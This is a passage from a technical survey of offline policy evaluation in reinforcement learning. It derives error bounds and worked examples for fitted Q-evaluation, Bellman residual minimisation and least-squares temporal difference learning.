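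2. Choose as fₖ the member of F with the smallest average of (f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the n records.

The estimate of the policy value is J(f_K). With f₀ = 0, the first round predicts one day's reward, the second predicts two days' discounted reward, and so on. The steroid rule covers at most seven days, so seven rounds are enough.

The method needs only ordinary regression software. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced it under this name in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* and compared it with importance sampling and two doubly robust estimators, which combine importance sampling with a fitted model. On a small grid world, it was about as accurate as the best competitor. On a simulated racing car, with camera images as states and about 94,000 recorded transitions, it was clearly the most accurate. The regressions for the car used convolutional neural networks, for which Bellman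 completeness is an unverified assumption.

### Targets made from the same data

The regression in round k estimates Tfₖ₋₁, but fₖ₋₁ was itself fitted to the same records. It may be too large at the next states that appear in the data, which would make the targets too high on average. If fₖ₋₁ were fixed in advance, the noise in the targets would have mean zero and the one-step analysis would apply directly.

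One remedy is to use a fresh batch of data in each round. With 50 rounds, each regression then uses 2% of the records, and its error is about √50 ≈ 7 times larger. Chen and Jiang instead reuse all the data and require the concentration inequality to hold for every target function that could arise. The union bound then covers |F|² pairs of functions, where one member of F supplies the targets and another is the candidate fit. This doubles the logarithm, so the regression error grows by a factor of only about √2. The inequality holds for all K rounds on a single high-probability event, so K does not appear in the statistical error.

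The proof is a small variation on the fast-rate argument. Let V = 1/(1 − γ) and suppose that all members of F take values in [0, V], so that the targets do too. Fix the function f that supplies the targets. Let g be the least-squares fit and g° the member of F nearest to Tf, and write D and D° for their distances from Tf in the norm ‖·‖_μ. The loss difference (g − y)² − (g° − y)² has mean D² − D°², and its variance is at most 4V²(D + D°)². As before, its average over the records is at most 0, and with u = log(|F|²/δ) Bernstein's inequality gives

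D² − D°² ≤ (D + D°) V √(8u/n) + 2V²u/(3n).

The left side is (D − D°)(D + D°). Dividing by D + D° and solving a quadratic inequality for D − D° leaves

D ≤ D° + 3.05 V √(u/n).

By definition D° is at most the inherent Bellman error, written B from here on. With probability at least 1 − δ, every round therefore satisfies

‖fₖ − Tfₖ₋₁‖_μ ≤ B + εₙ, where εₙ = (3.05/(1 − γ)) · √(log(|F|²/δ) / n).

For an infinite class, both functions in the pair have to be replaced by points from a net. Replacing f with a nearby net point changes the target by γ times their difference at the next state, and next states do not follow the data distribution μ. Two functions that are close on average over the recorded state-action pairs can therefore produce very different targets. The simplest solution is to measure distance in the net by the largest absolute difference. Jiang and Xie point out that this problem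 makes other complexity measures harder to use here. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, allow a different class in each round of a related algorithm. Their bound for one regression contains the logarithm of a product of two such covering numbers, one for the class that supplies the targets and one for the class being fitted. For the linear class with 20 features, parameter radius 10 and ε = 0.1, the log of the net size is 106, so the log for the pair is 212.

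### How the errors add up

Write eₖ = fₖ − Tfₖ₋₁ for the regression error in round k, and Eₜ for the average over dₜ, the distribution of the state-action pair at step t under the target policy. Since fₖ = eₖ + R + γPfₖ₋₁, and one step of the process turns dₜ into dₜ₊₁,

Eₜ[fₖ] = Eₜ[eₖ] + Eₜ[R] + γEₜ₊₁[fₖ₋₁].

J(f_K) is E₀[f_K]. Applying the equation K times, each time to the last term, produces a discounted sum of regression errors, the target policy's expected rewards over the first K steps, and a remainder γᴷE_K[f₀]. The true value J consists of the same K expected rewards plus γᴷE_K[Q]. Subtracting gives

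J(f_K) − J = Σ γᵗ Eₜ[eₖ] + γᴷ E_K[f₀ − Q],

where t runs from 0 to K − 1 and k = K − t. Jiang and Xie obtain the same sum by treating the K rounds as a problem that ends after K steps.

The error of the last regression counts in full, and earlier errors count less. With γ = 0.9 and K = 50, the first regression has a weight of only 0.006. By the coverage argument, |Eₜ[eₖ]| is at most √C‖eₖ‖_μ, so

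|J(f_K) − J| ≤ γᴷ/(1 − γ) + Σ γᵗ √C (εₙ + B) ≤ γᴷ/(1 − γ) + (√C/(1 − γ)) (εₙ + B).

The first term is the truncation error. It is 0.05 after 50 rounds at γ = 0.9, and 0.0003 after 100.

The coefficient C must now bound the mismatch between dₜ and the data at each step separately. Suppose the state includes the day of a ten-day treatment, the data come from the target policy itself, and discounting is mild. The occupancy then nearly matches the data, so its coefficient is close to 1. But each dₜ covers only a tenth of the records, so the coefficient at every step is at least 10, and the bound is more than three times as large.

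For a numerical example, take γ = 0.9, C = 4 and B = 0.01. The bias part of the bound is

2 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.2,

on a scale where J can be at most 10. The table adds the statistical part for a finite class with log|F| = 106 and δ = 0.05, leaving out the truncation error.

| Transitions | Statistical part | Bias part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.9 | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 million | 0.89 | 0.2 | 1.09 |
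| 10 billion | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bound is almost uninformative at a million transitions, and its two parts become equal only at about two billion. It is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual error may be much smaller.

The bias of 0.2 can occur, however. Suppose there are two states, A and B′, each of which always returns to itself with reward 0.5, so that Q = 5 in both. State A supplies a quarter of the data, and the target policy starts there, so C = 4. Let F contain a single function, equal to 5.2 in A and 5 in B′. In A, T maps 5.2 to 0.5 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.18. This is a change of 0.02 on a quarter of the data, so the inherent Bellman error is 0.02 × √(1/4) = 0.01. Fitted Q-evaluation must return the single function in F, so it overstates J by 0.2.

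Discounting keeps the sum of errors finite. Lee and Ryu study the long-run average reward, which has no discount, and look for the best policy rather than evaluating a given one. They stabilise the iteration by shrinking each fit towards zero. Their bound has one part that falls like 1/K and another that grows like K times the largest regression error. The range of the functions also grows with K, so the regression error is of order K/√n. Balancing 1/K against K²/√n gives K of order n^(1/6), so accuracy ε requires about 1/ε⁶ transitions instead of the usual 1/ε².

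### Divergence with the true function in the class

A two-state example due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) shows that we cannot replace B with the distance from Q to F in the bound for fitted Q-evaluation. State 1 always moves to state 2, and state 2 always returns to itself. There is one action and every reward is 0, so Q = 0. The single feature φ is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and F consists of all functions θφ, so it contains Q at θ = 0. The data are unlimited and weight the two states equally.

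If the current parameter is θ, the current function has value 2θ in state 2. Both states move there, so both targets equal 2γθ. The next parameter θ′ minimises

(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ′ = 6γθ, or θ′ = 1.2γθ. The parameter therefore grows without limit when γ > 5/6, unless it starts at 0. At γ = 0.9 it grows by 8% per round and is about 2,200 times its initial size after 100 rounds.

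The inherent Bellman error explains the failure. T maps θφ to the constant function 2γθ, but every member of F is twice as large in state 2 as in state 1. The nearest member has values 1.2γθ and 2.4γθ. It is off by 0.8γθ in state 1 and 0.4γθ in state 2, a root-mean-square error of about 0.63γ|θ|. Since θ can be arbitrarily large, B is infinite.

Restricting θ to [0, 5] keeps all predictions between 0 and 10, but the estimate can still be badly wrong. With γ = 0.9 and any positive initial value, θ rises to 5 and stays there. If the process starts in state 2, the estimate of J is then 10, the largest possible value, when the true value is 0. In this restricted class, B is about 2.9 and C is 2, so the theorem bounds the bias by about 41, which is correct but useless because the error can't exceed 10.

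van der Laan and Kallus attribute such instability to a mismatch of norms. T brings functions closer together when the norm is the largest absolute value, but least squares projects onto F in the root-mean-square norm under the data. The table follows one round with γ = 0.9 and θ = 1.

| Norm | Current f | Tf | Next fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Root mean square under the data | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.71 |

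Both norms increase over the full round. In the first row, T shrinks the function and the projection then enlarges it by more. In the second row, T enlarges the function and the projection reverses only part of the increase.

The outcome also depends on where the data lie. If a share w of the records comes from state 2, the multiplier is γ(2 + 2w)/(1 + 3w). At γ = 0.9 this is below 1 once w exceeds two thirds, which is why reweighting the regressions towards the states that the target policy visits can restore convergence. (Temporal-difference learning, which updates θ in small steps, diverges on the same equally weighted data under the same condition, γ > 5/6.)

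For some classes, the iteration cannot diverge under any data distribution. One example is the class F of all functions that are constant within each patient group for each treatment. Least squares then averages the targets within each group and treatment pair, and averaging never increases the largest absolute value. The iteration converges, though possibly to a biased answer. For the related operator that takes the best next action, Chen and Jiang prove that such a class is Bellman-complete exactly when patients in the same group have the same expected reward and the same chance of moving to each group under each treatment. Grouping by blood pressure, for example, does not meet this condition if older patients in a group deteriorate faster.

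### The finite-sample bounds from 2008 to 2019

Munos and Szepesvári (2008) and Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) proved early finite-sample bounds of this type for algorithms that search for a good policy. The first paper studies fitted value iteration, which repeatedly fits a regression to targets based on the value of the best next action. The second studies an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, using data from a single trajectory. Because the policy changes during the search, the coverage conditions compare the data distribution with the distributions that any sequence of policies could produce.

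Both papers measure approximation error as an average over the data distribution. Classical dynamic programming used the largest error over all states, which a regression on finitely many records cannot control when the state space is large.

| Work | Function class | Norm for approximation error | Statistical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and Szepesvári | infinite | average under the data | n^(−1/4) |
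| Antos and colleagues | infinite | average under the data | n^(−1/4) |
| Chen and Jiang | finite | root mean square under the data | n^(−1/2) |
| Le and colleagues | infinite, finite pseudo-dimension | root mean square under the target policy | n^(−1/2) |

According to Chen and Jiang, the 2008 rates stay at n^(−1/4) even without approximation error, although Munos and Szepesvári had already discussed the possibility of n^(−1/2). The improvement to n^(−1/2) comes from the fast rate for least squares. Halving the statistical error takes 16 times as much data at the older rate and four times as much at the newer one.

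With a misspecified class, the bound in Chen and Jiang still contains a term of order n^(−1/4), which is the geometric mean of the n^(−1/2) term and the approximation term and so never exceeds the larger of the two. In the notation used here, the approximation term is 2√C·B/(1 − γ)². In the numerical example this is 4, compared with 0.2 for evaluating a fixed policy. Optimisation multiplies the term by 2/(1 − γ) = 20, because a policy that acts greedily on a slightly wrong Q-function can lose a little at every step. The coefficient C must also cover every distribution that some policy could reach, so it may be larger than for a single target policy.

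Le and colleagues carried the n^(−1/2) rate over to infinite classes and to fitted Q-evaluation itself. Their bound on the error in J is

(√γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2)) · (√C (2B + ε) + 2V γ^(K/2) / √(1 − γ)),

where V is the largest possible value and ε is the accuracy that the sample size permits. The required sample size is proportional to 1/ε² and, up to logarithms, to the pseudo-dimension. They describe the factor of 2 on B as the price of the faster rate. With C = 4 and B = 0.01 the bias part is 1.2, six times the figure from the direct argument.

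Le and colleagues also define B for evaluation by averaging over the state-action pairs that the target policy visits, and the two-state example shows that the theorem fails under that definition. Suppose the process starts in state 2 and θ is restricted to [0, 5]. The target policy visits only state 2, where a member of F can match Tf exactly for every f in F, so their B is 0. The data cover state 2 with C = 2. The theorem implies that the error vanishes as n and K grow, but fitted Q-evaluation returns 10 when the true value is 0. The regressions minimise error under the data distribution, so B must be measured under that distribution too, as it is in Le and colleagues' theorem on policy learning.

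### Dependence on the horizon

A sharper propagation argument is possible for problems with a fixed number of steps H. Wang, Qi and Wong (2024, *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation*) consider n independent trajectories, undiscounted rewards between −1 and 1, and dynamics that may change from step to step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and fits a separate Q-function at each step.

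Every regression can have an error of order H/√n, since the values range up to H. Adding H such errors gives H²/√n, the order that Duan, Jia and Wang (2020) had obtained for linear functions. Wang and colleagues prove instead that the error is of order

√(H³κ/n) + H³ log n log H / n,

where κ is the average over steps of the mean-feature coverage coefficient. The gain comes from treating the leading errors as random quantities. Each has mean zero given the history up to its step, so errors at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. The sum of H variances of order H²κ/n is H³κ/n, and its square root grows like H^1.5.

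The leading term improves further, to order H/√n, if the density ratio at each step is also linear in the features. Under the target policy, the variances contributed by the individual steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H², so they cannot all be of order H². The earlier calculation could not use this fact because it averaged the variances over the data. With a linear density ratio, the proof can convert these to averages under the target policy, which introduces a coverage factor. The resulting rate matches the best known rate for problems with a small, finite number of states.

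These results require Bellman completeness at every step. The behaviour policy's density must also be bounded away from zero over the whole state and action space, which excludes settings where doctors never give a treatment in some conditions. The features must be smooth and not nearly collinear, and n must be at least of order H², up to logarithmic factors.

The second term matters more than one would expect from the name "higher-order". The next table sets H = 100 and ignores constants, logarithms and coverage. The total reward lies between −100 and 100.

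| Trajectories | H²/√n | H^1.5/√n | H/√n | H³/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The H³/n term dominates the improved leading term until n exceeds H³, and dominates H/√n until n exceeds H⁴. The sharper dependence on the horizon therefore applies only to very large samples.

Wang and colleagues also let the number of features grow with n, so that the fitted functions only approximate the complete class. Let a be the largest approximation error for Q-functions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a′ the corresponding error for density ratios. Without a condition on the ratios, the bias that remains with unlimited data is of order H²a. If the features also approximate the ratios, it is of order H²aa′ + H³a². With H = 10, a = 0.01 and a′ = 0.1, the bias falls from 1 to 0.2, again ignoring constants.

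The product aa′ has a simple explanation. With unlimited data and a linear class, the regression error eₖ is uncorrelated with every feature, so E_μ[h eₖ] = 0 for every h in F. If wₜ is the density ratio at step t, then

Eₜ[eₖ] = E_μ[wₜeₖ] = E_μ[(wₜ − h)eₖ].

The error in J therefore depends on how well F approximates both wₜ and Tfₖ₋₁. The same identity holds in the discounted problem. If each density ratio is within 0.1 of some member of F in root mean square, then 0.1 replaces √C = 2 in the numerical example, and the bias bound drops from 0.2 to 0.01. Fitted Q-evaluation achieves this without estimating any density ratio.

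For a fixed horizon and sufficiently smooth functions, the error in J then shrinks like n^(−1/2), even though the estimate of Q converges more slowly. Earlier analyses with neural networks had obtained only slower rates for J.

The simulations use a one-dimensional state, two actions and a spline basis, with 200 to 2,000 trajectories (n) and horizons (H) from 20 to 200. Over 200 repetitions, the error grows roughly linearly with the horizon, especially when the horizon is short relative to n. This agrees with the rate H/√n but is a weak test of the theorem. In the main plots the target policy is the behaviour policy, so every density ratio equals 1 and the basis represents it exactly. H³ is at least 8,000, which exceeds the largest n, so with constants near 1 the H³/n term would dominate the H^1.5/√n term in every run. The near-linear growth suggests that the bound on the higher-order term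 is pessimistic, at least in this simple problem.

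## Bellman residual minimisation with a second function class

Fitted Q-evaluation can diverge because each regression changes the target of the next. Bellman residual minimisation instead minimises a single loss over F, as in ordinary regression. The loss is the mean squared Bellman error under the data, ‖f − Tf‖²_μ, which is a natural choice because Q is the only function with zero Bellman error. This loss is hard to estimate because Tf is an average over next states, and each record contains only one next state.

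### The double-sampling problem

The obvious estimate replaces Tf with the one-sample target y = r + γf(s′, π) and averages (f(s, a) − y)² over the records. This can fail when transitions are random, as in the following example. The process begins in a state called start, receives no reward there, and moves to heads or tails with probability 1/2 each. The reward is 1 at heads and 0 at tails, and the process then ends. With γ = 0.9, the true values at start, heads and tails are Q = (0.45, 1, 0). Half the records come from start and a quarter from each of the other states. The table compares Q with the candidate f = (0.63, 0.9, 0.5), using unlimited data.

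| Candidate | Squared Bellman error | Variance of the target | Naive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| f | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.081 |

The naive loss is smaller for f, which overstates J by 0.18. The values of f at heads and tails are closer together, so its target at start varies less from one flip to the next. In general, the expected naive loss is

‖f − Tf‖²_μ + (average variance of y given s and a).

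In ordinary regression the noise term is the same for every candidate. Here the target depends on f, and so does its variance.

Baird (1995) proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state and action. If y and y′ are the two resulting targets, the product (f − y)(f − y′) has mean (f − Tf)², with no variance term. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that the minimiser of this loss has nearly the smallest squared Bellman error in the class, even if the class is completely misspecified. The excess error shrinks as the sample grows and depends on the complexity of the class. A simulator can supply the second draw, but hospital records contain only one next state for each patient at each step. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) therefore treats double sampling as the strongest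 of the data requirements it compares. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, the second draw is unnecessary because it would equal the first.

### Subtracting the noise

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) estimate the variance term and subtract it. The variance of y is the smallest expected squared error that any function of (s, a) can achieve when predicting y, so a regression over a second class G can estimate it. Write

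L̂(g, f) = (1/n) Σ (g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − rᵢ − γf(sᵢ′, π))²,

where f supplies the targets and g makes the predictions. The estimator f̂ solves

min over f in F of Ê(f), where Ê(f) = max over g in G of [L̂(f, f) − L̂(g, f)].

With unlimited data the variance cancels, and the objective becomes

M(f) = ‖f − Tf‖²_μ − min over g in G of ‖g − Tf‖²_μ.

If G contains Tf, the subtracted term is zero and M(f) equals the squared Bellman error. In the coin example with G = {Q, f}, M is 0 for Q and 0.049 for f, so minimising M selects Q.

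When G = F, the method is closely related to fitted Q-evaluation. For the analogous algorithms that search for the best policy, Chen and Jiang show that any fixed point of the iteration also solves the min-max problem. If the smallest value of the objective is positive, the iteration has no fixed point and oscillates. The min-max problem still has a solution then, but finding it can be hard. The solution has a closed form for linear functions (least-squares temporal difference learning), but the problem is generally nonconvex for neural networks.

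### The error bound

Two approximation errors enter the bound, both measured in root mean square under the data:

- ε_F is the smallest ‖f − Tf‖_μ over f in F. It is zero if F contains Q.
- ε_G is the largest value, over f in F, of the smallest ‖g − Tf‖_μ over g in G. When G = F this is the inherent Bellman error B.

The proof below adapts the one in Chen and Jiang to a fixed target policy, with finite classes whose members take values in [0, V], V = 1/(1 − γ). Split the objective at Tf, so that Ê(f) = A(f) + N(f) with

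A(f) = L̂(f, f) − L̂(Tf, f) and N(f) = L̂(Tf, f) − min over g of L̂(g, f).

The mean of A(f) is the squared Bellman error, and the variance of each record's contribution is at most 4V² times that mean. Let u = log(4|F||G|/δ). Bernstein's inequality and a union bound over pairs (f, g) then give, for all f at once,

½‖f − Tf‖²_μ ≤ A(f) + 14V²u/(3n).

N(f) would be zero if the regression over G returned Tf exactly. Some g in G may fit the noise better than Tf does, which can make N(f) positive, but by at most 8V²u/(3n). N(f) can also be negative because G may not contain Tf, and the same inequality gives N(f) ≥ −2ε_G² − 8V²u/(3n).

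Now compare f̂ with the member f* of F that has the smallest Bellman error, for which A(f*) ≤ 2ε_F² + 8V²u/(3n). Since Ê(f̂) ≤ Ê(f*), the inequalities combine to

‖f̂ − Tf̂‖_μ ≤ 2ε_F + 2ε_G + 5.04 V √(u/n).

The Bellman-error identity and the coverage argument convert this into a bound on J:

|J(f̂) − J| ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) · (2ε_F + 2ε_G + 5.04 V √(log(4|F||G|/δ) / n)).

The factors of 2 come from splitting square roots. With unlimited data, the squared Bellman error of f̂ is at most ε_F² + ε_G². For C = 4, γ = 0.9, ε_F = 0 and ε_G = 0.01, the bias in J is then at most 0.2, the same bound as for fitted Q-evaluation.

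The coverage condition is easier to satisfy than for fitted Q-evaluation. The function f̂ approximately satisfies its own Bellman equation, whereas each iterate of fitted Q-evaluation approximates the Bellman backup of the previous one. The data therefore only have to cover the occupancy d as a whole, not each step separately. There is also no truncation error from stopping after finitely many iterations.

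### What each approximation error does

If some f in F is within η of Q everywhere, its Bellman error is at most (1 + γ)η, and so is ε_F. It is not enough for f to be close to Q in root mean square under the data, because f − Tf also depends on f at the next states, which may be rare or absent among the recorded states.

At γ = 0.9, with unlimited data and ε_G = 0, the bias in J can therefore be as large as 19√C η. A bias of this size can occur in the earlier example, where states 1 and 2 alternate, every reward is 0.1 and Q = (1, 1). Suppose the process starts in state 1 and F contains f₀ = (0, 0) and q = (1.06, 0.94). In both states, q is within 0.06 of Q, but its errors have opposite signs, so its Bellman error is 0.114 in absolute value. Although f₀ is wrong by 1 in both states, its Bellman error is only 0.1. Minimising the Bellman error would therefore select f₀ even if T were known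 exactly, and the estimate of J would be 0 instead of 1, an error about 17 times η. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) likewise warns that the size of the Bellman error is a poor substitute for the error in the value.

A poor G, by contrast, can make the loss of a candidate f smaller than its true squared Bellman error, because the correction subtracts whatever part of Tf the class G cannot represent, as if it were noise. Suppose F = G = {f₀, Q} in the same example. The image Tf₀ is (0.1, 0.1), and the closest function in G is f₀. The corrected loss of f₀ is therefore 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, the same as for Q, and no amount of data can distinguish the two. The correction is harmful here, since the naive loss has no variance term when transitions are deterministic and would have identified Q.

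Adding the constant function 0.1 to G solves the problem, since f₀ then has a corrected loss of 0.01. The main advantage of a separate second class is that enlarging G while F stays fixed can never increase ε_G, whereas enlarging F can. Enlarging G does increase log|G|, however, and G can become too large. If all recorded state-action pairs are distinct and G can fit any set of targets exactly, then for every f some g in G makes L̂(g, f) zero, so the correction vanishes and the estimator again minimises the naive loss.

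### Removing the inherent Bellman error

For G = F, the bound contains the inherent Bellman error even when Q belongs to F. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) shows that this term is often unnecessary. The inherent Bellman error is a maximum over all of F, including bad candidates that the estimator will reject. The bound can instead depend on how well F represents Tf for candidates f with a small Bellman error. When Q belongs to F, F represents TQ exactly because TQ = Q.

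Zanette measures the failure of completeness in relative terms:

β = the largest value, over f in F other than Q, of (min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖_μ) / ‖f − Tf‖_μ.

It is the largest fraction of a Bellman error that F fails to capture. It lies between 0 and 1, since g = f is always an option, and it is 0 under completeness. By definition M(f) ≥ (1 − β²)‖f − Tf‖²_μ, so a small corrected loss guarantees a small Bellman error whenever β < 1. For a finite class containing Q, the resulting bound is, up to a constant and in the scaling used here,

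|J(f̂) − J| ≲ (1/(1 − γ)²) · (1/(1 − β)) · √(C log(|F|/δ) / n).

When completeness fails, the new bound multiplies the statistical error instead of adding a bias. In the coin example with F = {Q, f}, the inherent Bellman error is 0.127, which would leave a term in the older bound that does not shrink with more data. β is about 0.5, so the new bound is only about twice what it would be under completeness, and it goes to zero as the sample grows.

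β is small when the Bellman errors of candidates in F point mostly in directions that F can represent. The two-state example on which fitted Q-evaluation diverges shows that this can depend delicately on the problem. F consists of all multiples of the feature (1, 2), and the table gives β for several discounts.

| γ | Multiplier per round of fitted Q-evaluation | β | 1/(1 − β) |
|---|---|---|---|
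| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.447 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.992 | 130 |
| 5/6 | 1.00 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.976 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.903 | 10 |

With unlimited data the min-max estimator finds Q in every row except γ = 5/6, including the two rows where fitted Q-evaluation diverges. At γ = 5/6 each member of F is the best available fit to its own image, so the corrected loss is zero throughout the class. Close to that value the loss is nearly flat, and a small statistical error can hide a large Bellman error. (For convex classes, Zanette's more general theorem can reduce the factor to 1/√(1 − β).)

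The concentration argument requires a bounded class, which causes a problem in the last two rows. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the coefficient θ must lie in [0, 5]. The best coefficient for approximating the image of θ = 5 is 5.4, which is outside this range, so the nearest member of the class is θ = 5 itself. Hence β = 1, and the estimator cannot distinguish Q from the false solution at which restricted fitted Q-evaluation got stuck. Allowing coefficients up to 5.4 in G, but not in F, removes the tie.

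Zanette's theorem assumes that Q is in F, and β is much less useful without this assumption. If Q lies just outside a linear class and fitted Q-evaluation has a fixed point, that fixed point is the nearest member to its own image but has a non-zero Bellman error, so β = 1. A local version still helps. Let I(r) be the largest distance from Tf to F over candidates with Bellman error at most r, and suppose that I(r) ≤ b + βr for some b and some slope β < 1. With unlimited data, the inequality M(f̂) ≤ ε_F² then implies

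‖f̂ − Tf̂‖_μ ≤ (ε_F + b)/(1 − β).

The factor that slows convergence under realizability also multiplies the bias under misspecification. Computing the estimate does not require β, but computing a numerical guarantee does, and β depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### Testing the equations in chosen directions

Substituting h = f − g in the min-max objective turns the difference of squared losses into the average of

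2h(f − y) − h².

The one-sample Bellman error f − y now appears without a square, so one next state per record is enough. The function h acts as a test. If the average of h(f − y) is far from zero, f violates the Bellman equation in the direction h.

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on these tests alone. The analyst chooses a class H of test functions and keeps every f in F that satisfies

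|average of h(f − y)| ≤ √(u/n) · √(‖h‖ₙ² + u/n) for all h in H.

Here ‖h‖ₙ² is the average of h² over the records, u is of order log(|F||H|/δ), and all functions are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Dividing by the size of h makes the test independent of the scale of h, and the extra u/n limits the influence of test functions that are almost zero on the data. The smallest and largest values of J(f) among the remaining candidates form a confidence interval for J.

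The interval is valid under a condition weaker than realizability. F only needs to contain some function that passes every test exactly in expectation and gives the right value of J. In the coin example, suppose F contains only (0.45, 0.5, 0.5), which is wrong by 0.5 at both heads and tails. Its Bellman errors there are −0.5 and +0.5. If the only test function is the constant 1, these errors cancel, the candidate passes, and its estimate of J is correct. With a test function that is 1 at heads and 0 elsewhere, the candidate would fail and none would be left.

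H need not contain any particular function for the interval to be valid, but a poor choice of H can make the interval wide. In the alternating example, f₁ = (1.5, 0.5) passes the constant test at every sample size. If F = {Q, f₁} and the process starts in state 1, the interval stays at [1, 1.5] however much data is collected. Each endpoint is within 1/(1 − γ) times the largest |E_d[f − Tf]| of the policy's true value, where the maximum is over candidates that approximately pass the tests in expectation, so the best test functions detect Bellman errors along the target policy's path.

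One general-purpose choice for H is the set of differences between members of F, which extends the linear temporal-difference method to nonlinear classes. Another is a set of possible density ratios. Combining several sets gives a coverage coefficient no worse than that of the best set, but increases log|H|. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* describes the remaining design problem as finding a class rich enough to detect violations but structured enough to compute with.

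### Confidence intervals and misspecification

The corrected loss Ê gives a confidence interval in the same way. The interval is the range of J(f) over the set of f in F with Ê(f) at most some threshold. If Q is in F, then A(Q) = 0 because TQ = Q, and N(Q) exceeds 8V² log(|G|/δ)/(3n) with probability at most δ. With that value as the threshold, the set contains Q, and the interval therefore contains J, with probability at least 1 − δ.

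Jiang and Xie point out that this argument does not use completeness, which matters only for the interval's width. If G contains every Tf, all the retained candidates have small Bellman errors, and the interval shrinks like √(C/n)/(1 − γ)². The analyst can compute the interval without knowing C, but would need C to compute a plain error bound around J(f̂).

Without realizability, more data can turn a valid interval into an invalid one. In the alternating example with F = {f₀, q}, the true J is 1. If G contains f₀, q and their images under T, then Ê is 0.010 for f₀ and 0.013 for q in every dataset, because the transitions are deterministic and the errors have the same size in both states. The table uses δ = 0.05.

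| Transitions | Threshold | Candidates kept | Interval for J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.023 | f₀, q | [0, 1.06] |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | f₀ | [0, 0] |
| 200,000 | 0.006 | none | empty |

At 100,000 transitions the interval is [0, 0], which misses the true value by 1. At 200,000 it is empty, which reveals the misspecification. If G did not contain Tf₀, the corrected loss of f₀ would be zero and the interval would stay at [0, 0] for any larger sample, so the misspecification would go undetected.

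Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use such sets to choose the policy with the best lower endpoint. To allow for misspecification, they add to the threshold 39 times the squared Bellman error of the best candidate, measured under the worst distribution that any policy in their class can produce. In the example, this would keep both f₀ and q at every sample size, so the interval would contain the true value but remain [0, 1.06]. The analyst must also know the size of the misspecification in advance. Xie and colleagues suggest that model selection might remove this requirement, but leave it to future work.

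## Least-squares temporal difference learning when the Q-function is linear

For linear functions, the min-max estimator has a closed form, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD). Suppose Q = φᵀθ* for p known features φ and an unknown parameter vector θ*. Realizability then holds, but Bellman completeness may fail, and fitted Q-evaluation can diverge. If Q is not linear in φ, LSTD has a bias that more data do not remove.

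### The moment equation

Write φ′ for the features of the next state and an action that the target policy picks there. Since Q has zero Bellman error, the quantity r + γφ′ᵀθ* − φᵀθ* has mean zero given (s, a). Its mean stays zero after multiplication by any function of (s, a), including each of the p features. This gives p linear equations in p unknowns:

Aθ* = b, with A = E_μ[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] and b = E_μ[φr].

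LSTD replaces the expectations with averages over the n records and solves Âθ̂ = b̂. Its estimate of J is φ₀ᵀθ̂, where φ₀ is the mean feature vector over the starting states and the target policy's first action.

In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, A = (5 − 6γ)/2 and b = 0, which is why the min-max estimator finds Q at every discount factor except 5/6, where A is zero. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this example with random rewards to show that LSTD works under strictly weaker conditions than linear fitted Q-evaluation.

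### The next state as a noisy regressor

Averaging the Bellman equation over next states gives

R(s, a) = (φ − γE[φ′ | s, a])ᵀθ*,

so the expected reward is linear in an expected feature difference. If the records contained that difference, ordinary regression would recover θ*. They contain only φ − γφ′, which is the difference plus noise from the one next state that happened to occur. Regressing r on φ − γφ′ minimises the naive squared loss, so it has the double-sampling bias.

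The coin example shows the bias in a single slope. Let the only feature be Q itself, which is 0.45 at start, 1 at heads and 0 at tails, so that θ* = 1. At start the reward is always 0, but the regressor is −0.45 or +0.45 depending on the flip. This variation pulls the slope towards zero, to 0.71 even with unlimited data, so the estimate of J is 0.32 instead of 0.45.

Econometricians handle noisy regressors with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the regressor but not with its noise. The current features φ qualify because the next state is sampled only after φ is fixed. With φ as the instrument, the estimate is E[φr] divided by E[φ(φ − γφ′)], which is exactly 1 in the example. The version for several features is LSTD. In their 2026 analysis of linear coverage, Amortila and colleagues credit Bradtke and Barto (1996) with this interpretation and draw on the instrumental-variable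 literature for their error bounds.

### A single direction

Since Q satisfies the Bellman equation, the error in J has a simple form:

J(f̂) − J = (1/n) Σ (φ₀ᵀÂ⁻¹φᵢ) ηᵢ, with ηᵢ = rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Each ηᵢ has mean zero and absolute value at most V = 1/(1 − γ). The error is a weighted average of these noise terms, and the weights depend on the data's p-dimensional features only through the vector φ₀ᵀÂ⁻¹.

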